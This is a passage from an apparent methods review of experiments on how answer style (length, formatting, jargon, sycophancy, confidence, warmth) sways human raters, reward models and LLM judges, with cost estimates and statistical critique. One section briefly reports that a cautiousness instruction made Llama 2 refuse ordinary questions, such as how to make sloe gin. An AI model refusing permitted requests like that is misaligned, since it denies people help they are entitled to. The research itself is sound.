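The text-and-audio study gives a rough value of 0.241 for the correlation between two readers' ratings of the same response. With that correlation, three judgements on each pair have a design effect of $1 + 2 \times 0.241 = 1.48$, so 300 judgements on 100 pairs carry about as much information as 202 judgements on 202 different pairs. An unlimited number of judgements on a single pair would carry as much information as one judgement on each of about four pairs ($1/0.241$). The study's raters scored separate responses, and choices between edited versions may be more or less correlated, so a pilot study should estimate the correlation for those choices.

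The effective sample size also shrinks when one rater judges many pairs. If ten people judge 60 pairs each and the correlation between one person's choices is just 0.05, the design effect is $1 + 59 \times 0.05 = 3.95$. Their 600 judgements then carry about as much information as 152 independent ones. Recruiting more people to judge fewer pairs each reduces this loss and makes it harder for raters to guess the edited attribute.

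Repeated judgements are still useful when the experimenter needs a reliable verdict on each pair, for example to label training data. Broukhim and colleagues found that a single rater was unreliable, averages over three or four raters were moderately reliable, and averages over nine fell slightly short of the usual standard for good reliability.

### What a study costs

The estimate below is for detecting a 60% preference with one judgement per pair. It allows for 26% ties and assumes that one edit in ten fails its checks, so the experimenter starts with 293 responses to get 263 pairs. Language models can rewrite a response for about a cent. For crowd workers, the judging cost uses the $12 hourly rate and 79-second average per pair from the text condition of the text-and-audio study. The other rates and times are assumptions: three minutes to check a pair, at $20 an hour for a general checker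 or $100 for an expert, and four minutes for an expert to judge one.

| Cost | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting 293 responses | $3 | $3 |
| Checking 293 pairs | $293 | $1,465 |
| Judging 263 pairs | $69 | $1,753 |
| Total | $365 | $3,221 |

The total leaves out platform fees, filler items, excluded raters and the researchers' time. Asking for written reasons would raise the judging cost considerably; Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 for each submission. Detecting a 55% preference would cost about four times as much, or roughly $1,500 with crowd workers and $13,000 with experts.

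Checking is the largest expense in the crowd-worker study, which changes the advice about repeated judgements. With the correlation of 0.241, three judgements on each of 130 pairs give about the same precision as one judgement on each of 263. Using three judgements per pair reduces the crowd-worker total to about $250 because there are fewer pairs to check. With experts, it raises the total slightly, to about $3,300, because each judgement costs more than checking a pair. Fewer pairs also means fewer prompts, so an experimenter who wants to generalise to many topics may prefer single judgements on more pairs, even when that costs more.

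LLM judges cut the cost of judging to almost nothing but don't change the cost of checking. Broukhim and colleagues used model ratings to decide where human raters were most needed. When the models' scores for two responses were furthest apart, a single person's rating matched the full human panel's choice for 76% to 78% of prompts. When the scores were closest, it matched for only 49% to 52%. Two versions of one answer will often get similar scores, so this method may save little on edited pairs.

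Studying five attributes separately costs five times as much as studying one. Estimating each attribute's effect in every combination of the others takes $k \times 2^{k-1}$ comparisons for $k$ attributes, which is 4 for two, 12 for three and 80 for five. With 263 pairs in each comparison, the judging alone for five attributes would cost about $5,500 with crowd workers and $140,000 with experts. Each original response would also need 32 versions, all of which would have to be checked. Most experimenters will have to settle for estimating average effects, or one interaction that they have good reason to expect.

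### Adjusting ordinary comparisons instead

Statistical adjustment requires no editing. An analyst takes existing votes, measures attributes of each response, such as length, and includes them in a regression. The best-known examples date from 2024, when developers worried that models could climb leaderboards by writing longer answers.

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto, 2024) added an adjustment for length. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the method fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then sets the difference to zero and recalculates the win rate. The adjustment raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. AlpacaEval was built around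 GPT-4 as a judge, but its approach to length has remained in use beyond that generation of models.

Chatbot Arena's version, called style control, extends the Bradley-Terry model. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, gave each model $m$ a strength $\beta_m$ and added the differences in style between the two answers:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4)}}.$$

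The four $z$ terms are the differences in length and in the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists, and each $\gamma$ is the regression weight for one of them. The length term is the difference divided by the total length of both answers, so a gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had the largest weight. After the adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose in the ranking and GPT-4o-mini fell.

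Style control is now standard. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) has applied it to its leaderboard by default since May 2025, and publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. Compar:IA, a similar website run by the French government, also applies it by default. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st on Compar:IA and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

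It is unclear whether such moves make a ranking more accurate. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) compared rankings based on Compar:IA votes with seven tests of capability, such as science questions and coding tasks. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Good models may also format their answers well, in which case the adjustment removes part of a real difference in quality.

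The estimated effect of a feature also depends on what else is in the regression. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed about 137,000 decisive votes on Compar:IA and estimated how much the odds of winning rose with each standard deviation of extra bold text. Their last estimate uses only the roughly 127,000 votes for which every measurement was available.

| What the analysis takes into account | Change in odds |
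|---|---|
| Which models wrote the answers | +27% |
| The models and four other formatting features | +19% |
| The models, other formatting, length and language | +11% |

The votes are almost the same throughout, and there is no way to tell from them which figure is closest to the effect of bold text itself. Adding a measure of factual accuracy could change the figure again. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating the explanations would require an experiment that varies presentation while keeping the content fixed.

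### What adjustment assumes

An analyst who interprets an adjusted estimate as an attribute effect has to assume that the regression includes everything that both affects the votes and tends to accompany the attribute. In the invented example where longer answers were usually more complete, a regression that left out completeness would show a strong effect of length, and a million more votes would make that wrong estimate more precise without correcting it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledged this problem, noting that step-by-step reasoning, for example, might make an answer both longer and better.

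Editing avoids the assumption because both versions come from the same response. Accuracy, experience of the topic and everything else nobody thought to measure are the same in both, provided the rewriter left them alone. The experimenter still has to assume that the rewriter did so, but this is much easier to check than an assumption about all the ways in which answers differ.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that a regression can control for length only if each model has produced both long and short answers, which AlpacaEval doesn't check. If a model always writes long answers, the regression has to extrapolate to estimate how its short answers would have fared.

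MultiPref shows how little of an ordinary dataset may bear on one attribute. Ferrara and colleagues had 30,847 judgements after dropping ties, and exactly one response contained markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text, in only 26.4% of them. Getting 194 decided judgements between markdown and plain text would take nearly 1,000 new judgements of ordinary pairs or about 263 of edited pairs, ties included.

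When only one response used markdown, it won at odds of 2.7 to 1, or about 73% of the time. Ferrara and colleagues counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. One response was long by this measure in 58.7% of judgements, and it also won 73% of those. The result was similar at thresholds of 1.25, 2 and 3, but varying the threshold doesn't separate length from completeness, since a response with three times as many words probably also says more.

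Ferrara and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence in a dataset with simulated raters, whose biases they had set. Each response ended with a signature, and the raters favoured women's names by an average of 1.0 on the log-odds scale, which means choosing them 73% of the time between otherwise identical answers. Pairs that contained the same response under two names gave an estimate of 0.95. A simple count over all pairs in which the gender of the names differed, many of which also had different responses, gave 0.71. Response quality was unrelated to the names, so it didn't favour either gender, but raters often chose on quality, which diluted the effect of the name. A regression that included quality could correct this, if the analyst had a good measure of it.

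They also proved that if every rater favours an attribute to the same degree, votes on either kind of pair can't show whether the raters share a bias or the attribute makes responses better. Editing therefore doesn't remove the need for an outside standard of quality.

Adjustment is enough to show how far a ranking depends on style, because the ranking can be compared with and without it. It is also useful for screening many attributes in existing data and choosing a few to edit. It can support a causal conclusion if the analyst has measured the main alternative explanations, for example by using an answer key to record which responses are correct. A developer who plans to retrain a model to stop rewarding length needs stronger evidence, since a penalty based on a mistaken estimate could teach the model to leave things out. A few hundred edited pairs would cost little compared with the training.

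## Experiments on length, formatting and other style features

Bharadwaj and colleagues used edited pairs to compare how people, reward models and LLM judges respond to five features of chatbot style: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A sycophantic answer flatters the user or agrees too readily, and a vague one mentions many aspects of a topic but gives little detail on any of them.

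### Making and judging the pairs

The researchers used 100 response pairs for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, they took one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. Testing sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, so they generated questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used research questions about language technology, reasoning that vagueness clearly makes an answer to a scientific question worse.

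GPT-4o answered each question and made the pair by double rewrite, always adding the feature first and then removing it. The version without the feature was therefore rewritten one more time than the version with it. If the second rewrite lost some detail, the plain version would be at a disadvantage in every pair, and no pairs were made in the reverse order to offset this.

The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves and recruited 300 people through the online platform Prolific for each of the other features. The recruits lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English, had approval rates of at least 99% on earlier work and had passed Prolific's test for AI tasks. They earned $1 per submission, equivalent to $15 an hour. Each participant read the question and both answers, chose one or declared a tie, and wrote a short justification. Three people judged each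 pair, and the majority decided the human verdict.

Four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) evaluated the same pairs. All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, so their agreement is weak evidence of how reward models trained on other data would behave.

### Skew and miscalibration

For each pair $i$, let $y_i^{+}$ be the version with more of the feature and $y_i^{-}$ the version with less. The skew of a reward model $R$ over $N$ pairs is

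$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[R(x_i, y_i^{+}) > R(x_i, y_i^{-})\right],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is the model's preference rate. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the model prefers $y_i^{+}$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h_i$ record the human majority's choice in the same way. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the two differ:

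$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|.$$

The two measures can give different results. If a model picks the longer answer in five pairs out of ten and people pick it only in the other five, both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree about every pair.

### What people and models preferred

| Feature | Pairs with a human majority | Agreement among raters | Human majority chose the version with more | Reward models chose it |
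|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 95 | 80.7% | About as often as the models | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 91 | 77.3% | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Length | 89 | 71.9% | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Sycophancy | 85 | 74.1% | About 50% | Less often than people |
| Vagueness | 98 | 85.7% | Much less often than the models | About 61% |

People chose the lengthened answers in only a third of pairs. The loss of extra detail in the final rewrite can't explain this, because it would have made the longer version look better. The same loss could have produced some of the reward models' 60.1% preference for longer answers, so that result is less certain.

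The reward models chose the version with more jargon slightly less than half the time, so they were biased toward jargon only relative to people, who rejected it in four pairs out of five. The LLM judges stood out on sycophancy, choosing the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people were evenly split. The judges also differed widely from people on length and vagueness.

Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. That average covers a wide range, from 12.6% for structure to more than 50% for jargon and vagueness, and these figures need a baseline. If a model has a skew of $m$ and people have a skew of $h$, but the model's choices have no connection with theirs from pair to pair, the expected miscalibration is

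$$m(1-h) + h(1-m).$$

For jargon this baseline is 49%, so there is no sign that the reward models could predict which technical answers people would accept. A rule that always picked the plain version would have disagreed with the majority only 20.9% of the time. For structure, the baseline is only 19%, because people and models both chose the structured version about 90% of the time. Most of the agreement on structure comes from this shared preference and doesn't require the models to identify the cases where people preferred the unstructured version.

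### What 100 pairs can resolve

People preferred the response edited for length in 33.7% of 89 decided pairs, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 44%. For jargon, the interval is about 13% to 29%. Both intervals are below 50%, which is good evidence that people disliked both edits. Reward models favored the edits more often than people did, by about 26 points for each feature, with a margin of roughly 13 points either way.

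The study is too small to support finer conclusions. The four reward models scored the same 100 pairs, and if they are treated as one judge, their 60.1% for length has an interval from about 50% to 70%, so it may reflect hardly any preference for length. The even split on sycophancy is compatible with people choosing flattery anywhere from 39% to 61% of the time. The study also can't rank features whose miscalibration rates differ by only ten points, or show whether people tolerate length better in some topics than in others.

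Taking the majority vote makes human preferences look stronger than they are. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the shorter answer, a majority of three will choose it 65% of the time. Assuming that all raters and pairs are alike and nobody calls a tie, a majority rate of 33.7% for the longer answer corresponds to individual raters choosing it about 39% of the time.

Agreement among the raters was also low. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3. Three raters choosing at random would average 75%, since they would be unanimous a quarter of the time. The actual averages were 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy. Ties may have lowered these scores a little, but the raters evidently had trouble agreeing on which long or flattering answers were good.

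Measured miscalibration on length may partly reflect disagreement among human raters. If the raters shared a general lean towards brevity and otherwise chose at random, a second panel of three would disagree with the first on about 45% of pairs. A reward model that disagreed with the first panel equally often would look badly miscalibrated, even though it performed no worse than the second panel. Collecting a second set of human judgements on the same pairs would show how much of the disagreement comes from the model.

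### Making the weaker legal answer longer

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by clinicians and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer than the rejected ones. Because the pairs were not edited to differ only in length, the longer answers may also have been more complete.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to break this link with legal work in *JudgmentBench*, a benchmark of 30 tasks such as drafting a memo on a merger or analysing a deposition. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels by asking for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance. In the main study, 51 lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and preferred the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time.

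The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of those comparisons, and an excellent answer was typically twice as long as an intermediate one. With so few exceptions, no statistical adjustment could separate a preference for the better answer from a preference for the longer one. Lawyers preferred the higher level 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in length and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. This similarity doesn't rule out a preference for length, because they may have responded to which answer was longer without caring by how much.

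The researchers therefore kept each excellent answer and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, with the same quality instructions and a target length of

$$T = 2w_E - w_B,$$

where $w_E$ is the number of words in the excellent answer and $w_B$ the number in the original weaker one. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new weaker answer would need about 3,000. The gap stays at 1,000 words but changes direction. They accepted the first complete answer that came within 5% of the target and was longer than the excellent one.

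Twelve of the original lawyers returned to judge pairs they had seen before, this time with the longer weak answer. The order was random, and they couldn't declare a tie. Collection stopped at 300 judgements.

| | Excellent against intermediate | Excellent against good | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Excellent answer's win rate, originally | 74.4% | 64.2% | 70.3% |
| Its win rate after the reversal | 42.8% | 45.0% | 43.7% |
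| Points associated with length | 15.8 | 9.6 | 13.3 |
| Points remaining | 8.6 | 4.6 | 7.0 |

The excellent answers' win rate fell by 26.7 points, from 70.3% to 43.6%, so they lost more often than they won. The 95% interval for the fall is 11.3 to 41.1 points. This is about twice as wide as it would be for 300 independent judgements, because only 12 people made the judgements and some reacted much more strongly than others.

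### The 13.3 points and the 7.0 points

The last two rows of the table come from a simple model. It assumes that being longer helped the excellent answer at first exactly as much as being shorter hurt it later, and that nothing else about the comparison changed. If $L$ is the contribution of length and $Q$ the contribution of everything else, then

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

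Solving for the two contributions gives

$$L = \frac{0.703 - 0.437}{2} = 0.133, \qquad Q = \frac{0.703 + 0.437}{2} - 0.5 = 0.070.$$

Length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over an even split. The interval for $L$ runs from 5.7 to 20.5 points, and the interval for $Q$ runs from 0.7 to 13.2. The excellent answers probably had some advantage apart from length, but it could be very small.

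Yang and colleagues warn that these figures do not separate length bias from substance. A longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting the weaker answer may have changed its quality in other ways. Added substance is likely because they told the model "Do not pad responses with filler phrases" and then asked for perhaps three times as many words, which is hard to do without making further points.

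Under the model, if the new weak answers contained enough extra analysis to switch 10% of judgements in their favour on merit, the excellent answers' win rate would fall by $2L + 0.10$. The true contribution of length would then be 8.3 points instead of 13.3, and the original excellent answers' advantage apart from length would be 12.0 points instead of 7.0. If the extra words had made the weak answers rambling, the correction would go the other way.

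Yang and colleagues also describe no control group of unchanged pairs among those the lawyers rejudged, so the experiment can't show how far the win rate would have moved without the edits. Returning lawyers may have been more tired, less careful or inconsistent, all of which would pull the rate towards 50%. If it would have drifted from 70.3% to 60% with the answers unchanged, the same calculation would attribute about 8 points to length and less than 2 to everything else. But such drift couldn't take the rate below 50%, and it ended at 43.7%, so something about the longer answers appealed to these lawyers, though how strongly is uncertain.

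Yang and colleagues showed the length-reversed pairs only to people. On the original pairs, Claude Opus 4.8, one of the LLM judges they tested, preferred the higher level 89.0% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the lawyers. Claude may be better than the lawyers at judging legal work, or it may favor length more.

### Two questions about length

Prolific workers mostly rejected longer answers, while lawyers came to favour them. These findings may not conflict, because the two experiments differ in nearly every respect that could affect the result.

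| | Bharadwaj and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Type of pair | Edited: two rewrites of one answer | Regenerated: the weaker answer written afresh |
| Judges | Crowd workers | Practising lawyers |
| Task | One-sentence questions from the public | Professional legal work |
| Source of the extra words | An instruction to lengthen and "change nothing else" | A request for a longer answer, with a rule against filler |
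| Ties | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Longer answer won | 33.7% of pairs, by majority | 56.3% of judgements, after the reversal |

In the edited pairs, one answer takes more words to say much the same thing, and people usually don't like it better. This is the relevant evidence for a developer deciding whether a chatbot should pad its replies. It doesn't show how people would respond if the chatbot used the extra words to explain more, although some of GPT-4o's lengthened answers did add facts.

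The legal pairs show that a longer answer can beat one written to a higher standard, at least when the model has room to add material. A model could therefore rise in a ranking based on expert preferences by writing more. Whether the higher rank would be justified depends on what the additional pages contain, which someone would have to check against the law.

The studies also don't show that experts like length more than crowd workers do, because both the judges and the answers differed. Giving the legal pairs to crowd workers wouldn't help much, as few could judge the content. A more useful experiment would give lawyers three versions of one legal answer: the original, a padded version with no new points, and a fuller version of the same length as the padded one. Comparing the padded version with the original would estimate the effect of padding, and comparing the two long versions would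 estimate the effect of substance.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) came close to this design with LLM judges. One set of 50 pairs compared an answer with an expanded version about 2.8 times as long, which was meant to be no better. Another set of 25 compared a complete answer with a cut-off one. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, but they diverged on the expanded answers. The share of pairs in which a judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs, the last two are indistinguishable from zero. A judge that rewards completeness may or may not also reward padding, and a single figure for "length bias" would miss the difference.

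### Changing only the formatting

Formatting should be the easiest style feature to isolate, since fixed rules can remove it. *SteerRM* (2026) tests reward models on pairs meant to differ only in formatting. A language model writes an answer in markdown and then a copy without the markup. Automatic rules check that no markup remains, and the researchers read 50 random pairs to confirm that the copies kept the content.

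Few experiments of this sort have used human judges, and those have been small. Soumik asked two people to judge 30 pairs with the same content, one version in markdown and the other in plain prose. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the five LLM judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53%. Soumik concludes that the models' preference is a bias and isn't explained by markdown being easier to read.

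That is too strong a conclusion from two readers. Even if their 60 judgements were all independent, the 95% interval would run from about 44% to 70%, so a real advantage in readability is still possible. The most extreme LLM judges do seem to like markdown more than these two people did, but we can't tell from these data whether a judge at 73% does.

In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people preferred structured answers nearly 90% of the time, which suggests a much stronger taste for formatting, but the edit was looser. The researchers asked GPT-4o to make answers "more structured", which can involve reordering and rewording as well as adding bullets. They may also have drawn participants' attention to the edit by asking them to "pay close attention to the content and formatting of the responses". The published prompt for removing structure is identical to the prompt for removing sycophancy.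 This is probably a copying error in the paper, because people would be unlikely to favour one version so heavily if both had kept their lists. If GPT-4o did receive that prompt, the pairs differed in something other than structure.

In Compar:IA votes on unedited answers, the estimate for lists shrank even more than the one for bold text when the analysis included other features. Zilinskas and colleagues found that each additional standard deviation of list items was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning when they considered lists alone. After they controlled for other formatting, length and language, the figure was 1.7% and no longer statistically significant. They also tested whether formatting features reinforce one another, for example whether bold text helps more in an answer with headings, and found no reliable evidence that they do.

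A larger experiment would be inexpensive. If a program makes the edits, checking them takes little time. At the $1 per judgement that Bharadwaj and colleagues paid, judging 263 pairs once each would cost $263, and less if annotators didn't write reasons. That many pairs would be enough to detect a 60% preference for markdown over the same words in plain text. The experiment would not show whether people prefer lists to well-written prose, because turning a list into good prose means adding the connecting words that a list leaves out.

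## Experiments on correctness, confidence and warmth

An error in one of two answers usually matters more than a difference in formatting, because people may believe the error and act on it. Experiments on correctness, confidence and warmth have measured which answer people prefer, whether they believe an answer, and what they do as a result, often using a single name such as "trust" for all three.

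### Preference, belief and reliance

Suppose readers see the hedged and confident versions of the wrong leap-year answer, which says that an extra day comes every five years. An experimenter could ask them three things.

| Outcome | Question |
|---|---|
| Preference | Which answer would you rather receive? |
| Belief | How likely is it that this answer is correct? |
| Reliance | Is the next leap year after 2024 in 2028 or 2029? (With a payment for the right reply) |

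One reader might like the style of the confident version but doubt the five-year rule and reply 2028, while another might find the same version smug and still reply 2029. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) takes a related distinction from human-factors research, between trust, an attitude towards an adviser, and reliance, a choice.

To learn whether a tone misleads people, an experimenter needs to measure belief in both right and wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) does this with a measure called false trust:

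$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers judged correct}}{\text{all answers judged correct}}.$$

Suppose that a confident tone raises the share of right answers that people believe from 80% to 90%, and the share of wrong answers they believe from 40% to 60%. If half of all answers are wrong, false trust (the share of believed answers that are wrong) rises from 33% to 40%. If only one in ten is wrong, it rises from about 5% to 7%. A false-trust figure is therefore hard to interpret without the error rate. In the experiment, half of the AI's answers were wrong, and people accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation. Explanations that gave points for and against the answer produced the lowest false trust, though each group had only 25 people.

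### Six kinds of answer at two lengths

An early factorial study, Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2023), measured preference. (The later peer-review study has nearly the same title.) Wu and Aji took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each. The answers were of six types: correct, one minor factual error, several minor errors, several major errors, correct with spelling mistakes, and correct with grammatical mistakes. GPT-4 wrote each type in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50.

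Each of the 40 questions had twelve answers, which make 66 pairs. Showing every pair in both orders gave 5,280 comparisons. These were judged by 377 crowd workers, GPT-4 and Claude-1. Twenty "experts" judged a sample of 200. They had master's degrees or higher from English-speaking countries, but they weren't specialists in the subjects of the questions.

Wu and Aji summarised the choices as Elo ratings, a system from chess. An answer type with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ with probability

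$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model in different units.

| Answer type | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Several major errors, short | 937 | 832 | 710 | 782 |
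| Grammatical mistakes, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The crowd workers rated long answers with several major errors 55 points above short correct ones, so the long answer would win about 58% of the time. The experts rated the short correct answers 137 points above the long ones, so the short answer would win about 69% of the time.

The experts liked long answers too. Averaged over the six types, the longer version gained 154 points with the experts and 93 with the crowd. The two groups differed more in their response to errors. Adding several major errors to a correct answer lowered its rating by an average of 234 points among experts but only 50 among crowd workers. Careless clicking would pull all ratings closer together, shrinking the effects of length and errors alike, so it can't easily explain why length affected the crowd's ratings more than errors did.

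The experts made 200 comparisons, only about three for each of the 66 pairings. If the comparisons are treated as independent, the experts' 137-point gap has a 95% interval of very roughly −25 to 300 points, so the evidence that they prefer the short correct answer is only suggestive. The evidence that they differ from the crowd is somewhat better, since the two groups' gaps differ by 192 points, with an interval of roughly 30 to 350.

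The researchers regenerated the answers, then edited by hand any that lacked the requested mistakes. Their published examples for the stress question show how much besides correctness could change. The correct answer recommends exercise, sleep and support from friends. The one with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. It leaves out the good advice as well as adding bad advice, and some readers may have taken it for a joke. The 50-word answers probably lost useful suggestions too.

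Wu and Aji also asked the judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. GPT-4 became better at penalizing factual errors, but the crowd workers showed no significant improvement. The crowd workers probably missed many of the errors rather than forgiving them for the sake of a fuller answer, because errors they noticed should have lowered their accuracy ratings.

### Missed errors in assertive answers

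Hosking and colleagues asked about belief more directly. In their experiment with hidden instructions, one group of crowd workers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and another rated each answer's overall quality. The researchers checked a smaller set themselves. The table leaves out answers that raters marked as refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
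|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The crowd reported errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate for authoritative answers and at more than half of it for cautious ones. The crowd's shortfall was 17 percentage points larger for authoritative answers than for cautious ones, with a margin of about 15 points either way. The researchers' percentages seem to rest on only 50 to 60 answers per instruction, so it is uncertain whether the authoritative answers really contained more errors. The complexity of the language made no significant difference to how many errors the crowd reported.

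Crowd workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but little time to do so. They earned 60 pence for checking two answers for seven kinds of error, which at the median rate of over £13 an hour is less than three minutes' work. In that time, it is tempting to trust a confident answer instead of checking its facts.

### Excluding refusals

Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals because the cautious instruction had raised them to 24% of answers. For example, Llama 2, when instructed to be cautious, declined to explain how to make sloe gin and suggested consulting a licensed distiller. Excluding refusals can bias the comparison because a model may refuse the questions it would have answered worst.

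Suppose that a model gets 10% of 76 easy questions wrong and 50% of 24 hard ones. With no special instruction, it answers all 100, and its error rate is

$$\frac{76 \times 0.1 + 24 \times 0.5}{100} = 19.6\%.$$

When told to be cautious, the model refuses the 24 hard questions and answers the easy ones exactly as before. After the experimenter excludes the refusals, its error rate is 10%. The instruction appears to have halved the error rate, although no answer has become more accurate. Excluding refusals could explain part of the observed drop from 20.3% to 12.5%. It could also make raters look more vigilant with cautious answers, if they are more likely to miss errors on hard questions.

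Keeping the refusals in the analysis doesn't solve the problem, because a refusal contains hardly any facts to get wrong. Hosking and colleagues ran the analysis with and without refusals and reached much the same conclusions, which is reassuring. A cleaner comparison would use only the questions that the model answered under both instructions. This is possible because a model can answer the same question twice, whereas people in experiments usually receive only one treatment. The result would apply only to questions that the model answers when cautious. Editing avoids the problem of refusals because the rewriter adds hedges to an existing answer.

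### Hedges on right and wrong statements

A more recent experiment shows that hedges also affect reliance. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept statements from an AI partner. When the researchers hedged all the wrong statements and none of the correct ones, acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed.

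That result shows what perfectly placed hedges could achieve, but it can't separate the effect of hedging from a reaction to the errors. A second condition comes closer to separating them, because it placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which was right only 69% of the time. Acceptance of correct statements dropped from 87% to 49% when they were hedged. Acceptance of hedged wrong statements dropped from 57% to 41%, which wasn't statistically significant. Errors without a hedge were, if anything, accepted slightly more than before. The figures are rough, since only 13 correct statements and 29 wrong ones were hedged, but they suggest that people respond to a hedge whether or not the statement is correct.

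*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) varied the detail and confidence of answers and measured changes in belief, but its fact-checking task used only correct answers. This keeps accuracy from confounding the comparison, but the task can't show whether confidence also makes people believe errors.

Tone also affects whether corrections work. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how models respond when users state something false. The models often disagreed indirectly and mixed in affirmation. A study of 300 people found that this ambiguity may leave the misconception in place.

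### Warm versions of right and wrong answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, came close to a true edited-pair design. They used GPT-4.1 to write a right and a wrong answer to each of six factual questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in mirrors. A warm version of the chatbot then rewrote each answer with emojis and emotional words, opening with "Amazing question!" and closing with a friendly offer. Each of 199 participants saw either neutral or warm answers, three right and three wrong, and could search the web before choosing from four options.

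Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so the edit worked, although people already found the neutral version fairly warm. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants chose its answer. Someone who would follow a neutral wrong answer 35% of the time would follow a warm one about 53% of the time. The 95% interval for this effect runs from almost no change to nearly four times the odds.

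Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases agreement with the chatbot when it is incorrect. Their estimated effect was 0.72 on the log-odds scale for wrong answers and almost the same, 0.66, for correct ones. The first was statistically significant and the second narrowly missed significance, but that is not evidence that the effects differ. Warmth may simply make people more agreeable. It had no significant effect on accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because some people who rejected its answer chose another wrong option.

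Their analysis also adjusted for participants' confidence, the number of web pages they opened and the trust in chatbots they reported afterwards. A friendly tone could have changed any of these, so adjusting for them risks the bias that Montgomery and colleagues warn about. Comparing the two groups' unadjusted agreement rates would avoid it.

Whether someone checked the answers depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. The average effect of warmth on reliance is therefore taken over both people who check every answer and people who check none.

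### Warmth combined with personal context

The same three researchers crossed warmth with personal context in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). The 407 participants read about a fictional city considering a flood barrier, decided whether to approve a risk budget recommended by experts, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone, but it gave half of the participants praise and emojis and, separately, gave half of them analogies drawn from their own job, studies or hobbies. After the conversation, the participants decided on the budget again.

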